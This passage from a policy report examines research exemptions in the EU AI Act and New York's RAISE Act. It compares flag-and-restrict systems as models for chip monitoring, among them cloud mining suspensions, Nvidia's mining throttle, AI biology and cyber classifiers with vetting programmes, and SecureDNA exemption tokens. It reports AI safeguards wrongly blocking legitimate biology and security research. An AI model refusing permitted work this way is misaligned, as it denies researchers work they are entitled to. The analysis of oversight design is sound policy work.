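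If the Act did apply, the university would have to document the model, inform developers who build on it, adopt a copyright policy and summarise the training data. A free and open-source licence would remove the first two duties, unless the model was advanced enough to count as a systemic risk. But the Commission doesn't accept a research-only licence as open source. The university would therefore have to choose between a research-only licence, which supports its claim to a purely scientific purpose, and an open licence, which removes those two duties.

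In the third case, the university builds the model with a drug company that hopes to sell it as a research assistant. Article 2(6) doesn't apply because science is no longer the sole purpose. Article 2(8) exempts the project until the partners release the model or put it into service. If they release it as a consortium, the Commission would usually regard the coordinator as the provider, though it would judge each case separately. A university that coordinates the project could therefore be responsible for a commercial product.

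Many scientists adapt an existing model instead of training their own. Under the guidelines, they normally become providers of the adapted model only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the 256 chips in the protein example would need more than a year to use that much compute.

### Disagreements over how much research is exempt

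Some legal scholars fear that companies will exploit the exemptions, and others fear that the exemptions won't cover ordinary researchers. Before legislators adopted the final AI Act, Liane Colonna raised the first concern in a 2023 chapter, *The AI Act's Research Exemption: A Mechanism for Regulatory Arbitrage?* Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity to escape a rule, for example by having a university do a company's product development.

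Under the final text of the EU AI Act, a company can't sell a model and keep it exempt by calling it scientific. But it could still gain from research it doesn't release. An exempt model might generate training data for a commercial one, and Article 2(6) covers the exempt model's output. The commercial model would have to comply on release, but the research used to build it might never come under the Act.

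Wernick and Meding (2025) raise the opposite concern in *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*. They argue that the Act covers much ordinary AI research because leading conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models. They read Article 2(6) as protecting only the act of putting a model into service, which they consider separate from publishing it. They also doubt that uploading a model is part of research, citing a dictionary definition of research as systematic investigation.

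This reading of Article 2(6) is possible, but the article excludes the model itself, not just one thing its makers do with it. If a published model still qualified for the exclusion, publishing it would create no duties. It is less clear whether the model would still qualify, since anyone can download it for any purpose. The dictionary argument is weaker, because other scientists often need the code and the model to check a result.

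A university could also argue that giving away a model is not a commercial activity. Under the EU's guide to its product rules, that depends partly on how regularly an organisation supplies products and what it intends, and occasional supplies by charities usually don't count. A university that posts one model with a paper has a fair claim to similar treatment. Wernick and Meding argue that commercial activity under the Act includes professional work in general, because the Act exempts non-professional use. But they cite Article 3(4), which defines users of AI systems rather than suppliers. A company's research laboratory would find this defence harder to make.

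Wernick and Meding also argue that the research exemptions do not cover practices the Act bans, such as certain uses of emotion recognition. That is hard to reconcile with Article 2(6), which makes no exception for banned systems. Even if they are right about publication, many scientific models would face few duties, since the heaviest apply to high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

They asked the EU to confirm that researchers are free to publish. Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, likewise wanted detailed guidance and predictable safe harbours, and thought the exemptions suited collaborative research poorly. The EU has since amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged but postponed the main duties for high-risk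 systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. This gives researchers more time but does not clarify how the exemptions apply.

#### Models that companies keep for themselves

AI companies often use their most capable models internally, sometimes to help develop the next ones. If this counted as scientific research, Article 2(6) would exempt some of the most powerful models in existence. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo (2025) argues that it mostly doesn't count, because the words "specifically" and "sole" exclude any model with a second purpose and Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately.

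Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, to distinguish scientific research from product-oriented research. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate fault to study it would be scientific research, while a company using a model to make its AI chips run more efficiently would be doing product-oriented research.

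Recital 25 supports the distinction by purpose, but nothing in the AI Act limits scientific research to a small scale. Pistillo acknowledges that the Large Hadron Collider would fail a small-scale test, and that EU data-protection law describes scientific research broadly without mentioning scale. A regulator that applied the chemical rule to AI could deny the exemption to a national supercomputing centre because of its size. Distinguishing research by purpose is also difficult, because a discovery about how models learn may prove useful in a product years later.

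Companies can also argue that the Act doesn't cover a general-purpose model they put into service without placing it on the market, because Article 2(1) mentions only placing such models on the market. Pistillo answers that, under Recital 97, a provider that builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service has placed the model on the market. However, the same recital exempts models used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A university that used its language model only for its own research might qualify for this exemption even if Article 2(6) did not exempt it. A company using a model to build its next product would have a weaker case.

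### A compute threshold with a second test

The Commission's guidelines give developers a simple two-part indicator of whether they have a general-purpose model. A model is probably general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (speech or text, including computer code) or turn text into images or video.

Under the Commission's exceptions, a model that meets the indicator is not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, and a model that falls short may still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

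| Model | Training operations | Meets the indicator? | General-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on a broad range of text | 10^24 | Yes | Probably |
| Language model with a narrow range of abilities | 10^22 | No, too little computing | No |
| Model that only transcribes speech | 10^24 | Yes | No, too narrow |
| Model of weather or physical systems | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |
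| Model that only plays chess or video games | 10^24 | No, wrong kind of output | No |

The weather model uses ten times the threshold but still isn't classed as general-purpose, because it doesn't generate language, or images or video from text. Its narrow range of tasks confirms this. The climate institute could therefore train a very large weather network without taking on a general-purpose provider's duties or having to prove that its purpose was scientific. This exclusion protects specialised science better than Article 2(6) does, because it continues after publication and doesn't depend on who paid for the work.

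The Commission had proposed a different threshold during the public consultation. It changed the figure after deciding that several smaller models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic groups and other non-commercial bodies had trained them only for research.

The second test will protect fewer scientists if their models become more general. A network that predicts rainfall is easy to classify, but one that also reads research papers and answers questions about the forecast generates language. Its developer might then have to rely on the exception for narrow tasks, which leaves more room for disagreement. The guidelines, which set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, are also not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

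### Contesting a classification under Article 52

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is as capable as the most advanced models, and therefore presents a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then assess and reduce the risks, test the model, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. *Article 52*, the European Commission's version of the text with amendments up to 27 July 2026, sets out how a provider can contest the presumption. The 2026 amendments did not change this procedure.

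| Step | Deadline | Effect on the provider's duties |
|---|---|---|
| The provider notifies the Commission | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will | The duties apply once the model reaches the threshold |
| The provider argues that the model presents no systemic risk | With the notification | No suspension |
| The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments | None given | They end when the provider hears of an acceptance, and continue after a rejection |
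| The Commission designates a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel | None given | They begin when the provider hears of the designation |
| The provider asks the Commission to reassess that designation | At least six months after the designation, or after an unsuccessful reassessment | They continue unless the Commission changes its decision |

Suppose several universities plan an open language model that will take 1.2 × 10^25 operations to train. At the rate assumed earlier, a centre with 10,000 chips would finish in 35 days. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run begins, so the universities' two weeks to report would start once it was clear from their plan that they would pass the threshold. They would report the estimate to two significant figures and explain how they calculated it.

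To rebut the presumption, the universities would have to show that their model was less capable than the most advanced ones. They could submit test results or, before training ended, forecasts of them. The European Commission also recommends describing the model's size, design and training data. It treats "most advanced" as a moving standard, so a model that ranks among the leaders one year might not the next. Promising safety measures would not rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards these as ways to manage systemic risk, not as evidence that there is none.

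Before rejecting the universities' arguments, the Commission would have to send them a draft decision, let them respond and give them access to the file. Its final decision would have to include reasons. If it accepted the arguments, the universities would have to notify it again after any substantial change in the relevant facts.

The Commission has no deadline to reply, so training could finish before it does. That delay would be tolerable because Article 52 doesn't require anyone to stop or slow the run in the meantime. But the universities would still have to do the risk assessments and pay for the security, and they couldn't recover that time and money even if the Commission ruled in their favor.

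Article 52 offers reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission has designated, so a provider whose arguments the Commission rejected would probably have to go to court. Even a designated provider needs "objective, detailed and new reasons", and the Commission may decline to reopen the matter. The Commission decides on both the provider's arguments and any request for reassessment, so neither procedure is an appeal to a separate decision-maker.

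Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but not how many providers contested a classification, how long they waited or how many succeeded. A chip regulator that copied the procedure would need to add a requirement to publish these figures, or scientists could not judge whether an objection was worth the effort.

### New York's exemption for colleges

New York's exemption depends mainly on the institution. The governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). Under the current wording, the law does not apply to accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent such colleges and universities are engaging in academic research" on AI models (New York State Senate, 2026, *Section 1426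 Exceptions*).

The RAISE Act exempts accredited colleges only "to the extent" that they do academic work, so a college that sold a chatbot would not be exempt for that sale. The same section exempts Empire AI, a consortium that provides computing for research in New York, without that limit.

The university's language model would qualify for an exemption more easily under this rule than under the EU Act. Using the model in the laboratory is plainly academic research, and publishing it with a paper probably is too, though section 1426 doesn't define the term. In the joint project, the university could claim the exemption for its academic work, but the exemption would not cover the drug company. It also would not cover a national laboratory, hospital or independent research institute doing identical work, unless that institution was itself an accredited college. Universities in other states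 would not be covered either.

New York's college exemption will make little practical difference at first. The law covers developers with annual revenues above $500 million whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Some universities have revenues that large, but few could afford such a training run. California's comparable law has no college exemption, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but this is unlikely to affect the state's universities while the law applies only to the most advanced developers. An exemption would matter much more in a chip-monitoring scheme that examined smaller jobs.

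### Applying these rules to monitored chips

Article 2(8) would not work as an exemption from chip monitoring. It covers everything before release, including all of a model's initial training, so a scheme that copied it would exempt the runs it was meant to find. For the largest models, the EU can require notification before training is complete, and the European Commission expects providers of models with systemic risk to assess that risk from the start of the main training run. Those provisions are a better precedent for chip monitoring than Article 2(8).

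Telemetry also can't show what a model will be used for. Training the university's language model could produce the same power and memory readings whether the model stayed in the laboratory, appeared in a public repository or became a drug company's product. A reviewer would need other evidence, such as the grant agreement, the contract with the company and the licence. Even these might not be enough, since the university could decide to sell the model a year after training ended. The law could impose duties then, but it would be too late to affect the training by slowing the chips.

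The Commission's combination of a compute threshold and a second test is more useful. At the assumed rate, the 256 chips in the protein example would pass 10^23 operations in just over 11 days, so a meter that counted every operation as training would flag many long simulations at that threshold. A reviewer could then check what the job produced. Saved atomic positions would point to a simulation, and a weather network that could produce only forecasts would be outside the rule if the regulator adopted the Commission's test. Published examples like the Commission's would let scientists predict the reviewer's decision before starting a job.

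That second test requires access to files or to the model, and is valid only if they came from the flagged job. The EU guidelines mostly rely on providers to describe their own models, but a chip regulator would need attestation or a partial re-run to link the evidence to the job.

New York's approach would be easier to apply. A regulator could check a college's accreditation and record which chips it owned, without examining telemetry. But the regulator would still have to establish whether a job was academic research, especially if the college rented chips to companies. An unconditional exemption like Empire AI's would avoid that question, but it would cover any hidden commercial training.

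The EU Act's regulatory sandboxes let developers train and test AI for a limited time under a plan agreed with the authorities, which is close to declaring a workload. The 2026 amendments require each member state to have at least one sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. A chip regulator could agree a similar plan with a research group before an unusual run, so that reviewers could compare any later flag with the plan.

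Article 52 would need shorter deadlines to protect a flagged job. A provider can keep training while it contests a classification, but a scientist whose chips are running at a fifth of their speed loses time every day. A ten-day simulation would be over long before a six-month waiting period ended. Requiring new reasons would also be unfair to someone wrongly flagged, because the evidence that clears the job may have been in the file from the beginning.

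## Systems already in use that flag, restrict and reinstate users

Legal exemptions take months to obtain or contest, but a researcher whose simulation has slowed needs an answer within days. Automated systems that already restrict users offer better evidence about how to make decisions quickly. Cloud companies look for customers who mine cryptocurrency, AI developers block some questions about biology and hacking, and DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences. None of these systems polices AI training on a supercomputer, but their operators have all had to decide how to treat legitimate users.

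| System | Trigger | Restriction | Route back | Published rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud's mining rules | Apparent cryptocurrency mining | Google shuts down the project | Appeal to Google | None in Google's guidance |
| Nvidia's 2021 limiter | Ethereum mining on a gaming card | Mining runs at about half speed | None in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity checks | Suspicious requests above a threshold | A user or a whole organisation loses access to a model | Wait seven days or contact support | None in the documentation |
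| Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards | A request that looks like hacking | The model refuses or a filter blocks it | Vetted access, plus a form for reporting mistakes | None in the programme's documents |
| Anthropic's biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 | A request with possible harmful uses | A less capable model answers | Vetted access, promised for later | Restrictions fell by about 85% after a revision, but no error rate |
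| SecureDNA | An order that matches a hazardous sequence | The system denies the order | A signed exemption from a biosafety officer | 0.41% of genes denied, no random false alarms |

### Cloud projects suspended for mining

Cryptocurrency miners earn coins by making huge numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle. Like a simulation, mining can keep processors busy for days. Google Cloud tells customers that when they receive a mining alert, someone has usually stolen the project's credentials and is mining at the owner's expense. Google does not explain in this guidance how it detects mining.

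According to Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, a suspension shuts down everything the project is running, and the owner receives an email explaining how to appeal. After nine months, Google marks a suspended project for deletion, then deletes it about 30 days later. Owners are supposed to have a chance to fix a violation before a suspension, but an older Google help page says that Google may suspend a project without notice in a security emergency. On the same page, Google promised to reply to appeals within two business days, but added "in most cases" in a later version.

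Wrong suspensions can recur even when every appeal succeeds. Harrison (2019), in *Project repeatedly suspended*, describes a hobby project that processed data in chunks of one to two hours. Google suspended it four times for apparent mining, although Harrison was a paying customer and found no sign of a break-in. Each time Harrison appealed, Google reinstated the project two days later, then suspended it again after about a week. At that rate the project was down for two days in every nine. A ten-day simulation would take 12 days if it could resume from its saved state, and would never finish if it had to start over after each suspension.

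Support staff could not explain the suspensions or the reinstatements, but assured Harrison that it would not happen again. Google had apparently cleared the project three times without recording that its computations were legitimate, so the next flag restarted the process. A chip regulator could avoid this by automatically adding cleared simulations to its allowlist.

A Google product manager told Harrison that the company was investigating the case. He told another customer in the same discussion that people review suspensions and sometimes make mistakes, and that complaints on the forum came from a very small fraction of customers. If Harrison's account is accurate, human review failed to prevent four wrong suspensions in a row. The reviewers may have deferred to the detector, as the radiologists described earlier did, or they may have seen only the usage pattern that triggered the flag.

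Other users report worse outcomes. In *I am not mining Crypto.... my livelihood is at stake*, B3stats says Google suspended a project that was running 10,000 iterations of a statistical analysis of consumer preferences on eight virtual machines. Several appeals had not restored it by the time of the post. Another user suggested that eight machines working at full speed might have attracted attention. A small scientific simulation would use machines in the same way. Google may have had evidence that B3stats did not mention. Harrison's account has more support, because Google repeatedly reinstated that project.

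Google Cloud's appeal form is a poor fit for customers who have done nothing wrong. Google invites appeals after customers have completed "the remediation steps", and asks them what caused the issue, how they resolved it, whether it was intentional and whether anyone had compromised the project. It also advises them to check the project's logs, but the owner of an events website complained in *Project suspended for alleged crypto mining* that the suspension had cut off access to those too. A centre appealing against throttling would need to keep its job records where the restriction could not reach them, and the form would have to accept "nothing went wrong" as an answer.

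#### An exemption based on how customers pay

Google changed its rules on suspected fraud after its automated systems mistakenly shut down a business customer's services in June 2018. The customer published a complaint titled "Why you should not use Google Cloud". Google said it had reinstated the account less than an hour after the suspension, according to Tech Monitor.

The Register's *Google Cloud Platform reins in bot-driven account suspensions* (2018) reports that Google would no longer automatically suspend established customers for suspected fraud if they had followed its policies and paid by invoice. Customers who paid online would have five days to fix a problem. For everyone else, a second person would review the case before any suspension. Google also promised round-the-clock chat support and corrected a notice that gave customers three days before their accounts were deleted,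 when the policy allowed 30.

This is a registered-facility exemption for customers with a payment history. Google risks little by granting it because it already knows who those customers are and could recover money from them later. A university computing centre would probably qualify, but a new research group paying by credit card would not. The exemption covered suspected fraud but not mining, so it might not have helped Harrison, whose troubles began after Google announced it.

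Research centres also suspend miners. In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 worth of supercomputer time at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The universities cut off access for the researcher, who claimed to have been running tests. Nobody could have checked that claim from power readings alone. Because this was a real violation, it provides no evidence on how often such centres suspend people by mistake.

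Mining detection is the closest of these cases to chip monitoring, because the operator has to judge long, intensive computations from the outside. A mistaken suspension is harsher than throttling because it stops the work completely. But a Google customer can move to another cloud company, an option a supercomputing centre would not have with a regulator.

### A detector and throttle on gaming cards

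In 2021, when miners were buying up gaming cards, Nvidia sold a consumer graphics card that automatically slowed Ethereum mining. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced that the software for the new RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and cut mining speed by about 50 percent. ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reports that the limiter acted only on Ethereum's algorithm and similar ones, so some other currencies could still be mined at full speed. An Nvidia spokesman said the driver, the chip and its firmware authenticated one another to prevent removal of the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. One of Nvidia's own test drivers then removed the limit, and Nvidia reinstated it for a time, but it did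 not last, as Windows Central's *Did NVIDIA just give up on slowing the RTX 3060 down* and Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* report.

Wuebbling mentioned that people also used Nvidia's chips for weather simulation and gene sequencing, but gave no figures on whether the limiter ever slowed such work. The limiter could be expected to make few mistakes, because Ethereum mining was a single published algorithm with an unusual pattern of reading small pieces of data from random places in a table of several gigabytes. By contrast, AI training covers many programs that developers keep changing, and some of the sciences also use its most common operation, matrix multiplication.

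A 50 percent slowdown can cut a miner's profit by more than half. If a miner earns $4 a day from a card and spends $1 on electricity, halving the speed cuts the profit from $3 to $1 if power use stays the same. The miner would then take three times as long to recover the price of the card. A developer of a frontier model might accept a training run that took twice as long, so a regulator would need a much stronger throttle. That would do more harm to any simulation it slowed by mistake.

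Nvidia offered miners a separate line of processors, much as a regulator might offer scientists unrestricted chips that were unsuitable for AI. Its announcement did not describe any review or appeal process for gamers or scientists whose programs the limiter misidentified. The limiter is therefore a precedent for combining a detector and a throttle in a mass-produced chip, but not for protecting the chip's users. It also worked on one card at a time and did not have to recognise a job spread over hundreds of cards.

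### Blocked questions about biology

AI developers worry that their models could help someone make a biological weapon, so they use automated filters called classifiers to identify risky requests. Vaccine researchers and toxicologists ask many of the questions an attacker would ask. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" whose work is beneficial.

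One such researcher left OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, working overnight before a deadline. *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, the researcher's post on OpenAI's forum, reports that the agent stopped and displayed a warning about biological research. Most of the harm came from nobody being there to respond, as with a simulation. Asking for only the permitted part of the answer produced the same warning. The researcher had complained of much the same problem about a year earlier.

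Anthropic took a milder approach with Claude Fable 5. When a classifier flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 5, answered it. This resembles throttling, since the user still got some service, but Anthropic admitted that this meant Fable 5 was not "yet usable for professional biology research and drug development". The affected subjects included virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic promised to give professional biologists access through a vetting programme.

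The same announcement loosened the safeguards for everyday questions, such as those about symptoms or laboratory results. The change reduced biology fallbacks, in which the classifier diverts a request, by about 85 percent across Anthropic's products, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. That suggests the original setting caught a lot of harmless work, but the figure isn't an error rate, because it doesn't show how many of the diverted requests were harmless, before or after the change.

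OpenAI has gone further for approved laboratories. It trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, a model for the life sciences, not to refuse sophisticated biology questions and relies on vetted access as the primary safeguard, according to the model's documentation. This is close to a pure facility exemption, since whether the model answers depends mainly on who is asking.

Organisations that want to join OpenAI's separate biology programme for mainstream models must describe themselves and their intended uses. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two levels of access to the specialised model, each with its own safeguards, and a separate route for academic laboratories at US universities. Researchers on the academic route cannot connect the model to their own software through OpenAI's programming interface. These programmes are for institutions, so a biologist who works alone has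 no obvious way to get access. A registration scheme for supercomputing centres would leave independent scientists with the same problem unless they could apply through a centre.

### Blocked security research

Cybersecurity researchers have similar trouble, because they look for the same software flaws as criminals. In April 2026, several found that Anthropic's new safeguards had interrupted their work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that Tim Becker could not resume several sessions in which he was developing exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw. Once the classifier had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, and the researcher had to start again. A chip monitor could cause the same problem if it flagged a whole project over one unusual simulation, making all the group's later jobs look suspicious.

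OpenAI's response to suspicious requests has changed within a year. When the company launched its vetting programme in February 2026, *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* warned that monitoring might affect security professionals while OpenAI adjusted the classifiers. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that Codex passed high-risk requests to an older, less capable model. Users could get the better model back by verifying their identity, and could report mistakes with a command in Codex. The request logs showed the older model's name, so users could tell a restriction from an ordinary fault.

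*Cybersecurity checks* describes OpenAI's current API rules, which are stricter. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may cut off access to its most capable cybersecurity models. Customers can wait until a seven-day period ends or ask support to restore access sooner. OpenAI expects to affect only a small portion of traffic and admits that it may flag legitimate research, but *Cybersecurity checks* gives no error rate.

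If an organisation labels each request with a code for the individual user, OpenAI can suspend only that user, after a human review and warnings. Without such codes, it may suspend the whole organisation. A supercomputing centre with 2,000 users would have the same reason to tell a regulator which user ran each job. It could use codes instead of names, so that the regulator learned a researcher's identity only if a flag led to an investigation.

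#### Getting onto the approved list

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals more freedom. The table shows its three levels, as described in the latest version of *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Level | Who may apply | Main evidence | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | Identity check and a description of the work | Two days |
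| Red Team, for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's systems | Organisations | Accreditation, or proof of qualified staff and real tests | Two weeks, currently exceeded |
| Specialized, for tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Authority to test such systems and an explanation of why the lower level is insufficient | None |

Someone who applies for a higher level and qualifies for a lower one gets the lower one while the review continues. A chip regulator could sensibly do the same, letting a centre that is waiting for full registration run jobs of up to a few hundred chips without risk of throttling.

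Decisions can be quick for well-known people. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher who was blocked by Anthropic's safeguards and approved by its programme three hours later. The newsletter considered the block correct and said that published work and conference talks probably helped applicants. That would put newcomers at a disadvantage, but the programme offers small testing firms an alternative to formal accreditation. They can submit a year-old business registration, public information about their services, the qualifications of two testers, and a recent report or client reference. Small computing centres would benefit from a similar choice of evidence.

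Applicants Anthropic turns down can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. The programme's page describes no appeal to anyone outside the company and gives no approval rate. OpenAI announced in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding its own programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but did not report how many applicants it had refused. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the programmes help most blocked researchers or only the best connected.

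Some grounds for refusal are unrelated to the applicant's conduct. An earlier October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists the legal environment where an organisation operates, the risk that someone could force it to share its access, and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers. Under similar criteria, a national laboratory that did both climate research and weapons work might struggle to register any of its scientists.

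By default, approved organisations must let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, and the company can narrow or withdraw access if it sees violations. The Red Team level allows 75 users and the Specialized level allows 25. If an organisation exceeds its limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. Under a similar rule on a supercomputer, one administrator's mistake could interrupt hundreds of unrelated simulations.

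Approved users still run into blocks. In September 2026 Anthropic (2026) emailed a member of the programme, offering a form for reporting suspected false positives. Staff would review the reported block and use the feedback to improve the safeguards. The email also told the user to check, before reporting a block, that they were using the approved account and that the work was within the approval's scope. The same checks would catch many simple errors on a supercomputer, such as a job submitted under an expired project.

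AI developers can review a disputed block more easily than a chip regulator could, because they can usually read the request. Telemetry would show a regulator only the pattern of a chip's activity, and the centre would have to explain what the chip was doing. The vetting programmes are a better guide to registration than to detection. They suggest that a regulator could check a known institution within days, but would still need a way to correct mistakes afterwards.

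### Exemption certificates for dangerous DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers or make it on their own benchtop machines. Because some sequences could help someone start a pandemic, many manufacturers screen their orders. SecureDNA is a free automated screening system that its foundation launched in late 2022. It compares short pieces of each order with a database of hazards, without revealing the order to the database's operators.

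In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024) tested SecureDNA on more than 67 million base pairs of DNA that manufacturers in the United States, Europe and China had already made. The system flagged 0.91 percent of the genes and would have denied 0.41 percent. The researchers investigated every flag and found no random false alarms. All the denied genes were closely related to the hazard they had matched.

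Much of that accuracy came from preparing the database in advance. About 4 percent of the sequences shared at least one piece with a listed hazard, but nearly two-thirds of those matches were with pieces that also occur in harmless organisms. Baum and colleagues had removed such pieces from the working database by comparing it with large public collections of genetic sequences. Similar preparation could help a training detector if scientific centres contributed recordings of their simulations, though no public collection of telemetry is nearly as large as those genetic databases.

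Screening can correctly identify a sequence and still block legitimate work. A laboratory developing a vaccine against a dangerous virus, for example, needs parts of that virus, so the restriction should not apply to it. SecureDNA provides exemptions for such laboratories. The climate institute's case is similar, because its weather network really is AI training but should not be restricted.

#### Who issues, holds and checks an exemption

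The process, as Baum and colleagues and Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, describe it, has seven steps:

1. The SecureDNA Foundation in Switzerland issues a certificate to a national biosafety authority, which can then certify local biosafety officers, for example at universities.
2. A researcher chooses the hazards the laboratory needs and asks the local officer for an exemption token, a signed digital file that lists them.
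3. The officer approves the request and signs the token, using a certificate and a personal security key.
4. The researcher keeps the token, along with a device or app that produces one-time codes. For a token that covers a whole laboratory, the head of the laboratory also issues certificates to its members.
5. When ordering DNA, the researcher sends the token and a new code with the order. The manufacturer's software turns the ordered and exempt sequences into hashes, with help from servers that cannot read the order, and sends everything needed for the check to the hazard database.
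6. The database asks a separate service whether the code is valid. If so, it checks whether the order matches a hazard and whether the token covers that hazard.
7. The manufacturer receives the answer and fills or refuses the order. If an exemption has cleared a known hazard, the system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal department.

The database's decision is final on a benchtop machine, but a commercial manufacturer can treat it as advice and have its staff look into a denial. Baum and colleagues estimate that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial. If each review took two hours, as in the earlier chip example, 25 full-time reviewers could examine them all. Neither paper reports how many tokens officers have issued or refused, or how long researchers waited for them.

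The foundation can revoke a single token or a whole chain of certificates. Revoking a national authority's certificate would affect every laboratory below it, including those that had followed the rules. Sherman and colleagues also found weaknesses in how parts of the system authenticate one another. The developers have since fixed the main one.

#### What supercomputing centres could borrow

SecureDNA combines a facility exemption with a declared-workload allowlist. An institution that already knows the laboratory grants an exemption that covers only the listed hazards. For instance, a basic influenza token lets a laboratory order ordinary strains but not the parts unique to the 1918 pandemic virus. If supercomputing centres kept their own allowlists, as suggested earlier, a national science agency could certify them in the same way and revoke a careless centre's certificate.

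The token also covers close relatives of a listed hazard, so a researcher can order a slightly different version of a toxin gene without returning to the officer. Scientists who change their programs every day need the same flexibility. File hashes cannot provide it, so a chip regulator would have to define what counts as a close relative of an approved program.

The main difference is that the database checks the exact sequence the customer will receive, whereas a valid token on a chip would prove that somebody had approved a simulation, but not that the chip was running it.

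SecureDNA also sends the exemption with the order, so the approval is available during the check. Keeping the two apart can cause false alarms, as happened on 25 January 1995, when Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from northern Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice did not reach the crews of Russia's early-warning radars. The rocket was larger and flew higher than earlier research rockets from the site, and the crews thought it might be a missile from an American submarine. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin, and his nuclear briefcase was activated before tracking showed that the rocket was not heading for Russia. The same failure could occur, with far lower stakes, if a centre declared a simulation to one office and a different office controlled the throttle. An allowlist entry protects a job only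 if it reaches the detector, or the person who acts on its flags, before the job starts. The entry must also describe the job well enough for them to recognise it, even if the job is larger than any the centre has run before.
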